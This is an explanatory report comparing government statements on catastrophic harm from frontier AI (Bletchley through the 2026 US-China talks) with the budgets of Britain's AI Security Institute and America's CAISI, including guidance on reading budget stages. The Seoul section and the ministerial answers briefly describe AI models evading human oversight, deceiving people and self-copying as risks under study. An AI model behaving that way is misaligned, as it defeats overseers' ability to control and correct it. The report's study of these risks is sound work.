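# Government declarations on frontier AI catastrophe compared with AI safety institute budgets

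## What is being compared, and how are public budgets read?

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union jointly declared that there was "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Britain and the United States set up public bodies to study those risks at about the same time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a budget of £69.0 million in the financial year that ended in March 2026, according to the *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has $11.0 million a year, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two officials of the National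 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI.

The Bletchley warning is about frontier AI, which means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. The declaration's own definition also includes some narrower systems with dangerous abilities. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is now far behind it, so a government that wants to understand frontier AI has to keep examining new models for as long as companies build them.

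Declarations are compared with budgets here because a statement costs a government very little, whereas setting a budget requires it to choose between uses of money. Spending is therefore one test of how seriously a government takes a concern it has stated, though governments can also act through laws, some of which cost little. The test is especially relevant here because some of the harms in question could fall on later generations. People not yet born have no say in this year's budget, and a government that spends on their behalf gets little credit for it before the next election.

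### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and CAISI had the same name until June 2025. When Britain launched its institute, the government told the UK Parliament that it would enable the public sector to do safety testing and research. Without staff who can do this work, a government relies mostly on a developer's own account of what its model can do.

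Some testing happens before a model is released to the public. The AI Security Institute lists pre-release access to leading models among its resources, along with more than 100 technical staff. It also tests models after release. In one such test, it measured the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. This gap is useful to ministers because it suggests how long a dangerous ability stays in the hands of a few companies.

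AISI also does its own research on safeguards, alignment (getting a model to pursue what people intend) and control (keeping a model in check even if its aims are wrong). CAISI's tasks partly overlap with these. Gates and Szakal describe a body that would lead American testing of commercial AI systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, analyse the leading Chinese models, and assess AI progress. Standards work also suits CAISI because it is part of NIST, the country's measurement and standards agency.

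AISI advises ministers as well. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. The transcript one of those MPs published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes AISI's view, which AISI called highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. AISI also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

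AISI examines new models by agreement with their developers and, unlike a regulator, has no legal powers over those firms. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said Britain lacks legal powers to obtain access to models, a duty on companies to report incidents, and a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, praised AISI's technical capacity but wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). A government witness told a UK parliamentary committee that AISI complements the existing regulators and often talks to Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety.

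"Institute budget" here means public money given to an AI safety institute for one financial year, unless another period is stated. It is narrower than a government's total spending on AI risk. The budget pays for research, but not for inspectors or court cases, because no one has given the institute those jobs. A country that created an AI regulator would probably record the cost outside the institute's budget.

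### Reading an American budget

The US government's financial year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the calendar year it ends in. Budget figures for each year appear at several stages, and news reports often do not specify which stage a figure comes from.

The first public figure is usually the budget request, the sum that the president asks Congress to provide. NIST sends its proposal to the Department of Commerce, which sends its own to the White House budget office, and the president then sends the full budget to Congress. According to the timeline that Gates and Szakal presented in June 2026, NIST was spending the 2026 budget, waiting for Congress to settle 2027 and preparing 2028 at the same time. Writing that "CAISI's budget is rising to $28 million" could therefore mislead, because $28.0 million is the president's request for 2027, and Congress may provide more,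 less or no increase.

An authorisation is a law that permits spending up to a level but provides no money. In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Even if it passed, the bill would not give CAISI any money to spend. CAISI already operates without such a law, on money it receives through NIST.

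That money comes from an appropriation, the law that actually provides it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill for 2027, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), uses the words "the following sums are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury". Those words have no force until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. A small office is also easy to overlook in a bill of this size. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for 2027 across the departments and agencies that the bill covers. CAISI's present $11.0 million would be about one dollar in every 7,400.

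If Congress has not passed full-year funding by the start of the financial year, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that largely continues last year's funding. It did so for 2027, in a package that also extended several expiring programmes to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The stopgap runs out on the same day. In November, negotiators had still not settled the full-year levels, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. So at the start of December 2026, two months into the 2027 financial year, CAISI's $28.0 million was still only a request.

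NIST as a whole shows how much the stage matters. Gates and Szakal put four figures side by side, in millions of dollars:

| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House committee stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
| Without projects that members of Congress added | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |

The president proposed to cut NIST's budget from its 2026 level, by 54% in the top row and 28% in the bottom row. Both percentages are correct, and they differ because much of the 2026 total was for local projects that members of Congress had added and NIST had never requested. The same proposal would have increased CAISI's funding by $17.0 million, so a change in an agency's budget is a poor guide to whether the budget of an institute inside it will rise or fall.

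### Reading a British budget

Britain's financial year runs from April to March, so the British year 2025-26 and the American year 2026 overlap by only six months. The British stages also differ, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally count on getting the money it asks for. Readers therefore mainly need to know whether a figure is a plan, a later revision of the plan, or a record of what was spent.

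A spending review settlement is a plan in which the Treasury sets each department's spending limits for several years ahead. The 2025 review set DSIT's resource budgets (day-to-day costs) up to 2028-29 and its capital budgets up to 2029-30. Each year the department asks Parliament for that year's money in a Main Estimate early in the year and a Supplementary Estimate towards the end, when it knows more about its needs. Outturn is what the department actually spent that year.

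DSIT's day-to-day budget for 2025-26 can be reported as a modest rise or a very large one, depending on the baseline. The Supplementary Estimate put it at £1,177.5 million, which was 9.8% more than the Main Estimate of the same year, 36.1% more than the previous year's outturn, and 192.5% more than the spending review figure. All three comparisons come from one row of one table. The total also includes £502.1 million of depreciation, a non-cash accounting charge for the wear and ageing of assets.

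AISI's figure is also easy to misread. The £69.0 million appears in a table of research and development spending that, DSIT notes, does not represent a firm commitment. The earlier plan for the year was £66 million. The table shows zero for 2024-25, which DSIT explains by saying that AISI "was established at the start of 2025-26". But Britain launched the institute in 2023, and it was testing models well before 2025, so its earlier funding was presumably recorded under another heading.

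Reorganisations can also break a series of figures. In July 2026, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out, Burnham's government distributed DSIT's functions among other departments and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office. When cyber-security teams moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT a year earlier, DSIT restated its past figures to include them, but the budget was not transferred until the Supplementary Estimate. The same may happen with AISI, in which case a jump in Cabinet Office spending on AI would partly reflect AISI's transfer.

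### Announcements, and how to deflate them

Governments tend to announce funding as multi-year totals, which must be annualised (divided by the number of years they cover) before they can be compared with annual budgets. For example, if an institute receives £50 million a year and a minister promises it £250 million over the next five years, the announced sum is five times the annual budget, but the institute's funding is still £50 million a year.

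Annualising a multi-year budget assumes equal spending each year, which is seldom the case in real programmes. DSIT's memorandum mentions a fund for life sciences manufacturing worth "up to £520 million, with £70 million in 2025-26", so about 13% of the maximum fell in that year. "Up to" marks a ceiling, while the "at least £40 million over 5 years" that the same memorandum gives for turning university research into companies marks a floor, averaging £8 million a year.

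Suppose the invented minister announces the £250 million in March, and in November the finance minister announces "£400 million for AI safety", which includes that money. Only £150 million is new, but someone who adds up the two press releases will get £650 million, even though both are accurate. This is called double announcement, and it can happen without bad faith because departments and finance ministries each have reasons to publicise the same decision.

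On 24 October 2026 the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026). The announcement previewed a Budget due on 28 October, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News). Adding the sum from both the preview and the Budget would count the same money twice. The Treasury release also gives no period for the AISI funding, although it promises "£10 million per year" for work on AI and jobs. Until the period is known, the £120 million cannot be annualised, and it should not be treated as a 174% rise on the £69.0 million for 2025-26.

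Programmes can also be renamed or lose a little funding between announcement and budget. In March 2025 the government announced £42 million for "AI Exemplars", trials of AI in public services. DSIT's later budget lists the same programme as "AI Frontiers", with £40.5 million after an adjustment under the Barnett formula, which governs the funding of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

### Money for building AI and money for using it

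An institute's budget is easier to interpret when compared with two other kinds of AI spending by the same government. Capability spending is public money for developing AI or its inputs, such as computing power, research and stakes in AI companies. One example is the £60 million that the Treasury added in October 2026 to its Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI firms. Adoption spending is public money for putting AI to use in government, public services, science or business. AI Frontiers is a small example, and a much larger one is the $5 billion that the US government pledged in July 2026 for AI in publicly backed research (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

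Some spending is hard to classify, because not all of an AI safety institute's budget goes to safety and some money outside it helps with safety. The Treasury's October package included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Under the definitions above, this counts as adoption spending because the money puts AI to use, but its purpose is protection. AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The cost of building them counts as capability spending, and AISI's budget does not show the benefit of using them. In the United States, Gates and Szakal say the increase for CAISI is meant, among other things, to speed up AI innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI.

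The spending ratio puts the categories together. It is an institute budget divided by the same government's capability and adoption spending over the same period:

spending ratio = institute budget ÷ (capability spending + adoption spending)

If the government funding the invented institute at £50 million a year has also promised £2 billion over four years to build and adopt AI, the promise is worth £500 million a year and the ratio is 50 ÷ 500, or 10%. Forgetting to annualise the £2 billion gives 2.5%, which makes the institute look badly neglected. If someone annualises the £2 billion but uses the institute's five-year headline of £250 million, the ratio becomes 50% and the institute looks lavishly funded. The two wrong ratios differ by a factor of twenty, although the spending is the same. Because both parts of a ratio are in the same currency, a British ratio can be compared with an American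 one without an exchange rate, as long as the parts of each ratio cover the same period.

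## What have governments said about catastrophic harm from frontier AI?

The Bletchley Declaration uses the word "catastrophic" once, in its fourth paragraph. It first says that AI could improve health, education, food security, science, clean energy, biodiversity and the climate, and help countries meet the United Nations' development goals. It then discusses risks from AI already in use, such as bias, loss of privacy and deceptive content, all of which it calls "critically important", before turning to frontier AI.

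The Bletchley Declaration names two sources of substantial risk from frontier AI. One is deliberate misuse, and the other is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model does things nobody wanted and people cannot easily stop it. The declaration expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier models amplifying other problems such as disinformation. Its warning of catastrophic harm covers both misuse and loss of control, since it says the harm may be "either deliberate or unintentional".

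The Bletchley Declaration does not define a catastrophe or give a probability or date for one. An engineered pandemic would presumably qualify, and so might a cyberattack that closed a country's hospitals for a month. The declaration does not mention extinction, although the idea was already widely discussed. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The declaration does not mention future generations either. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* quotes Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, on "the long-term future of our children and grandchildren", but this was his comment as host and not part of what the other signatories agreed to.

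### What the Bletchley signatories undertook to do

The declaration uses the words "we resolve" in four sentences. The signatories resolved to work together on trustworthy AI, to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and to keep up a global dialogue along with that research. The declaration also uses "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times, including in its central promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", so each government can decide for itself when action is appropriate.

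The signatories promised no money. The word "investment" occurs once, where they cite accelerating investment in technology as a reason to study the risks urgently. The closest thing to a spending commitment is an item in their shared agenda, under which countries would build policies that include "developing relevant public sector capability and scientific research". An AI safety institute is such a capability, but the signatories set no minimum size, so a country could have kept its word by hiring only five people. They also set no deadline, and the only future date they mentioned was 2024, when they hoped to meet again.

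The declaration's signatories also said that developers of the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and named safety testing and evaluations as ways to meet it. A finance ministry could reasonably have read this to mean that companies would bear much of the cost.

The document's signatories included both the United States and China, along with the European Union, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and most of the larger economies, though not Russia. New Zealand joined in October 2024, according to the UK government.

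### A real consensus, or too general to bind anyone?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge, published *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) during the summit. It presents the signatures as evidence of an international consensus that frontier AI carries significant risks and could cause catastrophic harm if safety is not a priority. To Ó hÉigeartaigh, the range of signatories, including Kenya, the United States and China, suggested that countries had far more room to agree than people often supposed.

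Amanda Brock, head of the open-source industry body OpenUK, told ITPro that the Bletchley Declaration would need practical detail. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, doubted that it could reach independent programmers, who in Thacker's view were close behind the large companies and would not be fully transparent with their governments. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* welcomed the number and importance of the signatories but hoped for later agreements "with teeth". Rashik Parmar of BCS, the British professional body for computing, welcomed the attention to present problems such as disinformation, which Parmar considered more pressing than "speculation about existential risk".

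These two readings are compatible, and Ó hÉigeartaigh held a version of both. The signatories agreed that catastrophic harm is possible but left open what to do about it. This probably made agreement easier to reach, because a government could accept the warning without changing its own plans. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the test would be cooperation on "the concrete governance steps that need to follow", and hoped that the next summit, in South Korea, would produce a consensus on international standards and monitoring. In the same comment, he asked governments and companies to make resources available to the academics and civil society groups who could improve safety evaluation, which was still an immature science in 2023.

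### Seoul: severe risks and a promise of thresholds

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two main texts, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an annex on safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to a longer Ministerial Statement. The leaders wrote only of a "broad range of risks", while the ministers' statement is still the most detailed account of frontier AI risk that a large group of governments has accepted.

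The word "catastrophic" no longer appears in either text. The ministers wrote instead of "severe risks", which they tied to particular abilities. A model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups, to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. It could also pose one if it were able or inclined "to evade human oversight" by getting round its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission.

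The Seoul wording is arguably stronger in substance, even though "severe" is a milder word than "catastrophic". The ministers had turned a general worry about catastrophe, which nobody can test for, into things that an AI safety institute could measure, such as whether a model helps a novice to make a nerve agent or tries to copy itself to another computer. They also recognised an "increasing role" for governments in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models, whereas the Bletchley text had emphasised the role of developers.

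The ministers' main undertaking concerned thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model's risk would become severe unless someone took measures against it. They planned to identify these with companies, academics and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals" for consideration before the next summit, in France. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said more firmly in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that "we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The ministers had signed only an ambition to develop proposals for others to consider, though it had a date, which the Bletchley promises lacked.

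AI safety institutes also got more attention in Seoul, where leaders supported efforts "to create or expand" them and ministers planned to share testing data and work on common guidelines through them. Neither group promised money for this work. The Ministerial Statement mentions "financial investment" in its section on innovation, where ministers recognised that governments have a role in prioritising such investment for AI development, alongside research and training.

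Sixteen technology companies made a separate set of commitments at the summit. Those that had not already published a framework explaining how they would measure the risks of their frontier models agreed to do so before the French summit. The governments had the same deadline, but the companies' commitment was easier to check because it required them to publish a document.

China, one of the two countries that build most of the world's leading models, signed at Bletchley but signed neither Seoul text, so it did not endorse the more exact wording on loss of control. Its officials attended and took part in the second day's discussion, and the British government said in its press release that it looked forward to "continued engagement". Brazil and Ireland had also signed at Bletchley but did not sign the Ministerial Statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

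### Paris, and the two refusals

The French summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, without the word "safety" that had been in the Bletchley summit's title. The Council of the European Union's copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), circulated to member states a few days before the summit, shows the change of emphasis in its title. Sixty countries signed the statement, including France, China and India, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. They wanted to widen access to AI, make it sustainable, and ensure that its development was "transparent", "safe" and "secure and trustworthy". This was the first of these summits to have AI's energy use on its agenda.

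"Safe" is one of several desirable qualities in that list. The signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not describe catastrophic or severe harm. The risk they singled out for further work was to the integrity of information. They did not set any thresholds, so the deadline ministers had given themselves in Seoul passed without a joint result.

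Britain and the United States both declined to sign. A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". Five months later, the minister Baroness Twycross repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter answering a question from the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). Taken at face value, the explanation means that Britain found the text too weak on danger.

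Not everyone accepted the government's explanation for refusing to sign. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was difficult to find anything in the statement that the government could disagree with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. The prime minister's office denied that the United States had influenced the decision and said it was about "our own national interest". The suspicion that Britain objected to the environmental content can be dismissed, because at the same summit it signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought that, whatever the reason, the refusal put Britain's reputation as a leader on safe AI at risk.

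The American government gave no formal reason for refusing to sign. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentions earlier reports that it disliked the wording, which included references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, according to the transcript published as The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. The two governments that had set up the first AI safety institutes thus rejected the same text for different reasons, as Britain said it wanted more on security while the United States wanted less talk of safety.

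### From safety to security

*Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025, is mostly about building AI faster and selling it abroad. It also warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose "novel national security risks", such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The plan gave CAISI the lead role in testing frontier models for these risks, working with their developers.

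That covers the misuse half of the Bletchley warning, in somewhat more detail than the original. The plan treats the other half, loss of control, as a reliability problem for people who want to deploy AI. It acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and says this unpredictability makes AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It calls for a research programme on interpreting and controlling models.

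The next summit, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, had many more participants, but its declaration used much weaker language. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsing it, including the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran, along with the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives the original count as 86 countries and two organisations, so a few governments joined after the declaration came out.

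The words "risk", "harm", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear in the 2026 declaration. One section, "Secure and Trusted AI", comes close to these subjects. In it, the signatories noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". At Bletchley in 2023, the signatories had affirmed that deepening their understanding of the potential risks was "especially urgent".

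The declaration also commits governments to little. Participants "take note of" a charter on access to AI, a network of scientific institutions and a set of principles for retraining workers, among other things, and nearly every item is labelled "voluntary" or "non-binding". The security item is a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can use. No government promised money. Unlike the Bletchley and Seoul texts, the declaration mentions "future generations", but in a sentence about the AI-enabled world they will inherit, which does not suggest that this world might be dangerous.

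"Security" also changed meaning from one document to the next. In the British objection in Paris it referred to threats to the nation, and in the American plan it referred to weapons and hackers. The New Delhi phrase, "security in AI systems", could mean little more than software that resists attack. Both institutes had dropped the word "safety" from their names during 2025, so the same vocabulary now covered both a testing programme for bioweapons risk and a library of best practice.

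The declaration does not show that governments had stopped believing frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. It had roughly three times as many endorsers as Bletchley's, and wording that satisfies the United States, China, Russia and Iran together is likely to be bland. The host had also chosen to focus the summit on access, skills, energy and growth. Individual governments' answers to direct questions about the danger are better evidence of their views.

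### What British ministers said about losing control

Members of the British Parliament asked about catastrophic harm from frontier AI twice in the winter of 2025-26, and Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied both times. In his first reply, on 17 December (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*), he acknowledged that unintended behaviour "could lead to loss of control over advanced AI systems", a possibility which "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". AISI's job was to gather evidence so that the government could understand these risks.

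A more pointed question followed in February, about what mechanisms were in place to coordinate preparations across government for loss-of-control scenarios. The second reply, dated 5 March (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), repeated that many experts take the possibility seriously but omitted the earlier words about close attention. It described AISI's research on whether models could evade human control and how inclined they are to act against their developers' aims, but named no coordination mechanism. If such plans existed, a minister might have had reasons not to describe them, but a reader of the answer would learn only that research was under way.

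In both replies, the minister attributed the worry to experts, neither sharing nor disputing it. This was more cautious than the position Britain signed up to in 2023, when it said itself that there was potential for catastrophic harm.

Both replies do give a sum of money, which is unusual among official statements on this subject. The money is for the Alignment Project, a consortium led by AISI that funds alignment research. The project was distributing "up to £15m" in December and "up to £27m" by March, an 80% rise in the ceiling in under three months. The consortium has several funders, so the British taxpayer is not necessarily paying all of the money, and Narayan did not say over what period it would be spent.

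The British position on legislation softened over the same months. In July 2025 Twycross wrote that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation". By March 2026 the government said it would legislate "where needed", based on evidence, and "where any serious gaps exist".

The British government strengthened its language again at the end of November 2026, when Burnham read AISI's warning about human control of AI to MPs and called for global action. No British statement on loss of control since Bletchley had come from someone so senior in government.

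### The United States and China in late 2026

When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, Xi argued for keeping AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs on the technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and to set up a communication channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups because they could help stop disputes from escalating.

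The American text, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), refers throughout to "super intelligence", or SI. Trump uses the term as a new name for AI in general, including the kinds already in use, so a "channel for SI incidents" is a channel for AI incidents, and the wording is not evidence of greater concern. It sounds much more alarming than anything since Bletchley because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, which many of them think would be the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

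The White House also said that both sides had agreed to the new name. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official versions, and the Chinese one has "AI" wherever the American one has "SI". They otherwise barely differ, though the next exchange was to take place by November in the American version and in November in the Chinese one.

Neither government described any harm in these texts or defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained what kind of event would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Still, a line of communication and a scheduled meeting are more definite than most of what the summits produced. A hotline would barely show up in a budget, because it needs a few officials and a secure connection.

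The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, around a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump opposed international rules for AI, and Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi again said AI should stay under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China had not joined the Seoul statement two and a half years earlier, in which ministers warned about models that evade human oversight, but it was now pressing the United States on a similar concern.

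On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would be a substantial commitment, since it rules out a class of weapons use altogether. But Bessent announced it in a television interview, and Voice of America did not find it in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Without a text, it is unclear what "involved" requires, for example whether an officer has to approve each strike or only the general plan.

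### The statements side by side

The table's last column lists only sums of money mentioned in the statement itself. Some of these governments announced funding separately at about the same time.

| Text | Date | Strongest words on harm | Most concrete undertaking | Money promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (28 countries and the EU) | November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Support a research network on frontier AI safety; build public capability | None |
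| Seoul Declaration (10 countries and the EU) | May 2024 | "broad range of risks" | Support creating or expanding AI safety institutes | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (27 countries and the EU) | May 2024 | "severe risks", including weapons and evading human oversight | Aim to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the French summit | None |
| Paris statement (60 countries, without Britain and the US) | February 2025 | Risks to the integrity of information | Continue work on transparency | None for safety |
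| US AI Action Plan | July 2025 | "novel national security risks" | CAISI to lead tests of frontier models for those risks | None |
| British written answer | December 2025 | "loss of control over advanced AI systems" | Fund alignment research | Up to £15 million, through a consortium |
| New Delhi declaration (90 countries, the EU and a UN fund) | February 2026 | "potential security aspects" | A voluntary collection of tools and good practice | None |
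| British written answer | March 2026 | "loss of control over advanced AI systems" | Fund alignment research; legislate "where needed" | Up to £27 million, through the same consortium |
| US and Chinese statements after the Washington summit | September 2026 | "risks", "incidents" | An incident channel; a further exchange by or in November | None |
| US account of the Shenzhen talks (spoken) | November 2026 | None reported | Humans always involved in military decisions that use AI | None reported |

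## How much does Britain spend on its AI Security Institute?

On the plans published so far, AISI has £60 million for the current financial year, 2026-27, £9.0 million less than the year before. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million without saying when the money would arrive. AISI's yearly budget could rise to £90 million or £180 million, depending on how quickly it gets the money.

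| Money for AISI | When announced | Years covered | Annualised figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI | 2023 | No yearly split | Unknown |
| £66 million | April 2025 | 2025-26 | £66 million |
| £240 million | June 2025 | 2026-27 to 2029-30 | £60 million |
| £69.0 million, replacing the £66 million | Early 2026 | 2025-26 | £69.0 million |
| £120 million, additional | October 2026 | Not stated | £30 million, if spread over the four years to 2029-30 |

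### From the taskforce to a flat budget

AISI grew out of a taskforce on advanced AI models, which the government set up with an initial £100 million in 2023, some months before the Bletchley summit. Ministers announced the money as a single sum. Spread over exactly two financial years, until April 2025, it would average £50 million a year, but the actual pace of spending could have been quite different.

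DSIT (2025) gave the first yearly figure in April 2025, when it allocated AISI £66 million for 2025-26, about 0.5% of a £13.9 billion research budget. By the Supplementary Estimate, the figure had risen to £69.0 million. DSIT gave no reason for the increase because it explained only changes of more than 10% in that table.

The government's June 2025 Spending Review promised AISI £240 million as part of £2 billion for a national AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The review set day-to-day budgets for three years. If the £240 million covers the same period, it averages £80 million a year, up from the £66 million AISI had been getting.

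The £240 million should be divided over four years. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published research plans that allocate AISI £60 million a year from 2026-27 to 2029-30. That is 9% less than the original plan for 2025-26, and 13% less than the £69.0 million AISI ended up with that year. If inflation is 2% a year, £60 million in 2029-30 would buy about what £55 million bought in 2025-26, which is a fifth less than AISI's budget in that year.

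According to a footnote to the plans, the funding reflects "planned activity to maintain current operations". It is hard to see how AISI could do this on less money, unless 2025-26 included one-off costs, which DSIT does not mention. The footnote shows that in late 2025 the government had no plan for AISI to grow before 2030, although companies were releasing more capable models every few months.

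Of the nine lines in the same table, only AISI's and Britain's contribution to European Union programmes fall between 2025-26 and 2026-27, and DSIT expected the EU contribution to fall for technical reasons. Funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which pays for high-risk research, rises from £184 million to £400 million by 2029-30. The National Measurement System, which maintains the country's standards for physical measurement, gets £558 million over the four years, more than twice AISI's total.

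DSIT called these figures a guide and said it would move money between years and programmes as needed, so AISI could have received more than its budget line shows. In March 2026, four weeks before the lower budget took effect, a member of the House of Lords asked what ministers were doing to strengthen AISI's "capacity, resources and global partnerships". Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, listed partnerships, including agreements with CAISI and Singapore's institute. She gave no figure for resources and did not say that AISI might receive more than its budget line.

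### Why the accounts show nothing before April 2025

The zero that DSIT recorded for AISI's research spending in 2024-25 is a misleading baseline for measuring the budget's growth. DSIT's explanation, that AISI began at the start of 2025-26, conflicts with its earlier documents. In a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee on 24 February 2025, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, described a team of scientists already working with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. AISI opened applications for a grant fund on 5 March, according to DSIT. On 4 April, three days into the new financial year, DSIT called the £66 million "continued investment".

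The most likely explanation is a change in bookkeeping. The table covers only research and development, under the international statistical definition, and AISI would appear in it only once DSIT classed its costs as research and gave it its own line. Before April 2025, DSIT may have recorded similar costs as running expenses or within a larger programme. The table does not show which. Its row for "other DSIT programmes" rose by £29.8 million between the two years, whereas a fall would have suggested that AISI's money was previously counted there.

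As a result, the table gives AISI's increase over the previous year as £69.0 million, or "100%". A percentage increase from zero is undefined, and the table lacks the 2024-25 figure needed to calculate the true increase. A researcher relying on this row could wrongly write that Britain went from spending nothing on an AI safety institute to spending £69 million within a year. Someone using it to total spending since Bletchley might omit as much as £100 million from before April 2025.

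### The additional £120 million

HM Treasury described the October money as an additional investment that would pay for AISI to test new systems, do research and develop technical standards. Neither the announcement nor the main press reports included the period the money covers. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) gives a period of three years for a smaller item in the same package, a research institute on AI and the economy. If AISI's money also covers three years and starts in April 2027, it comes to £40 million a year. This is a guess, because the Treasury can set a different period for each item.

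The table below adds the new money to the £60 million a year that AISI was already due to get.

| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | AISI's yearly budget | Change from £69.0 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-27 to 2029-30 | £30 million | £90 million | +30% |
| 2027-28 to 2029-30 | £40 million | £100 million | +45% |
| 2027-28 and 2028-29 | £60 million | £120 million | +74% |
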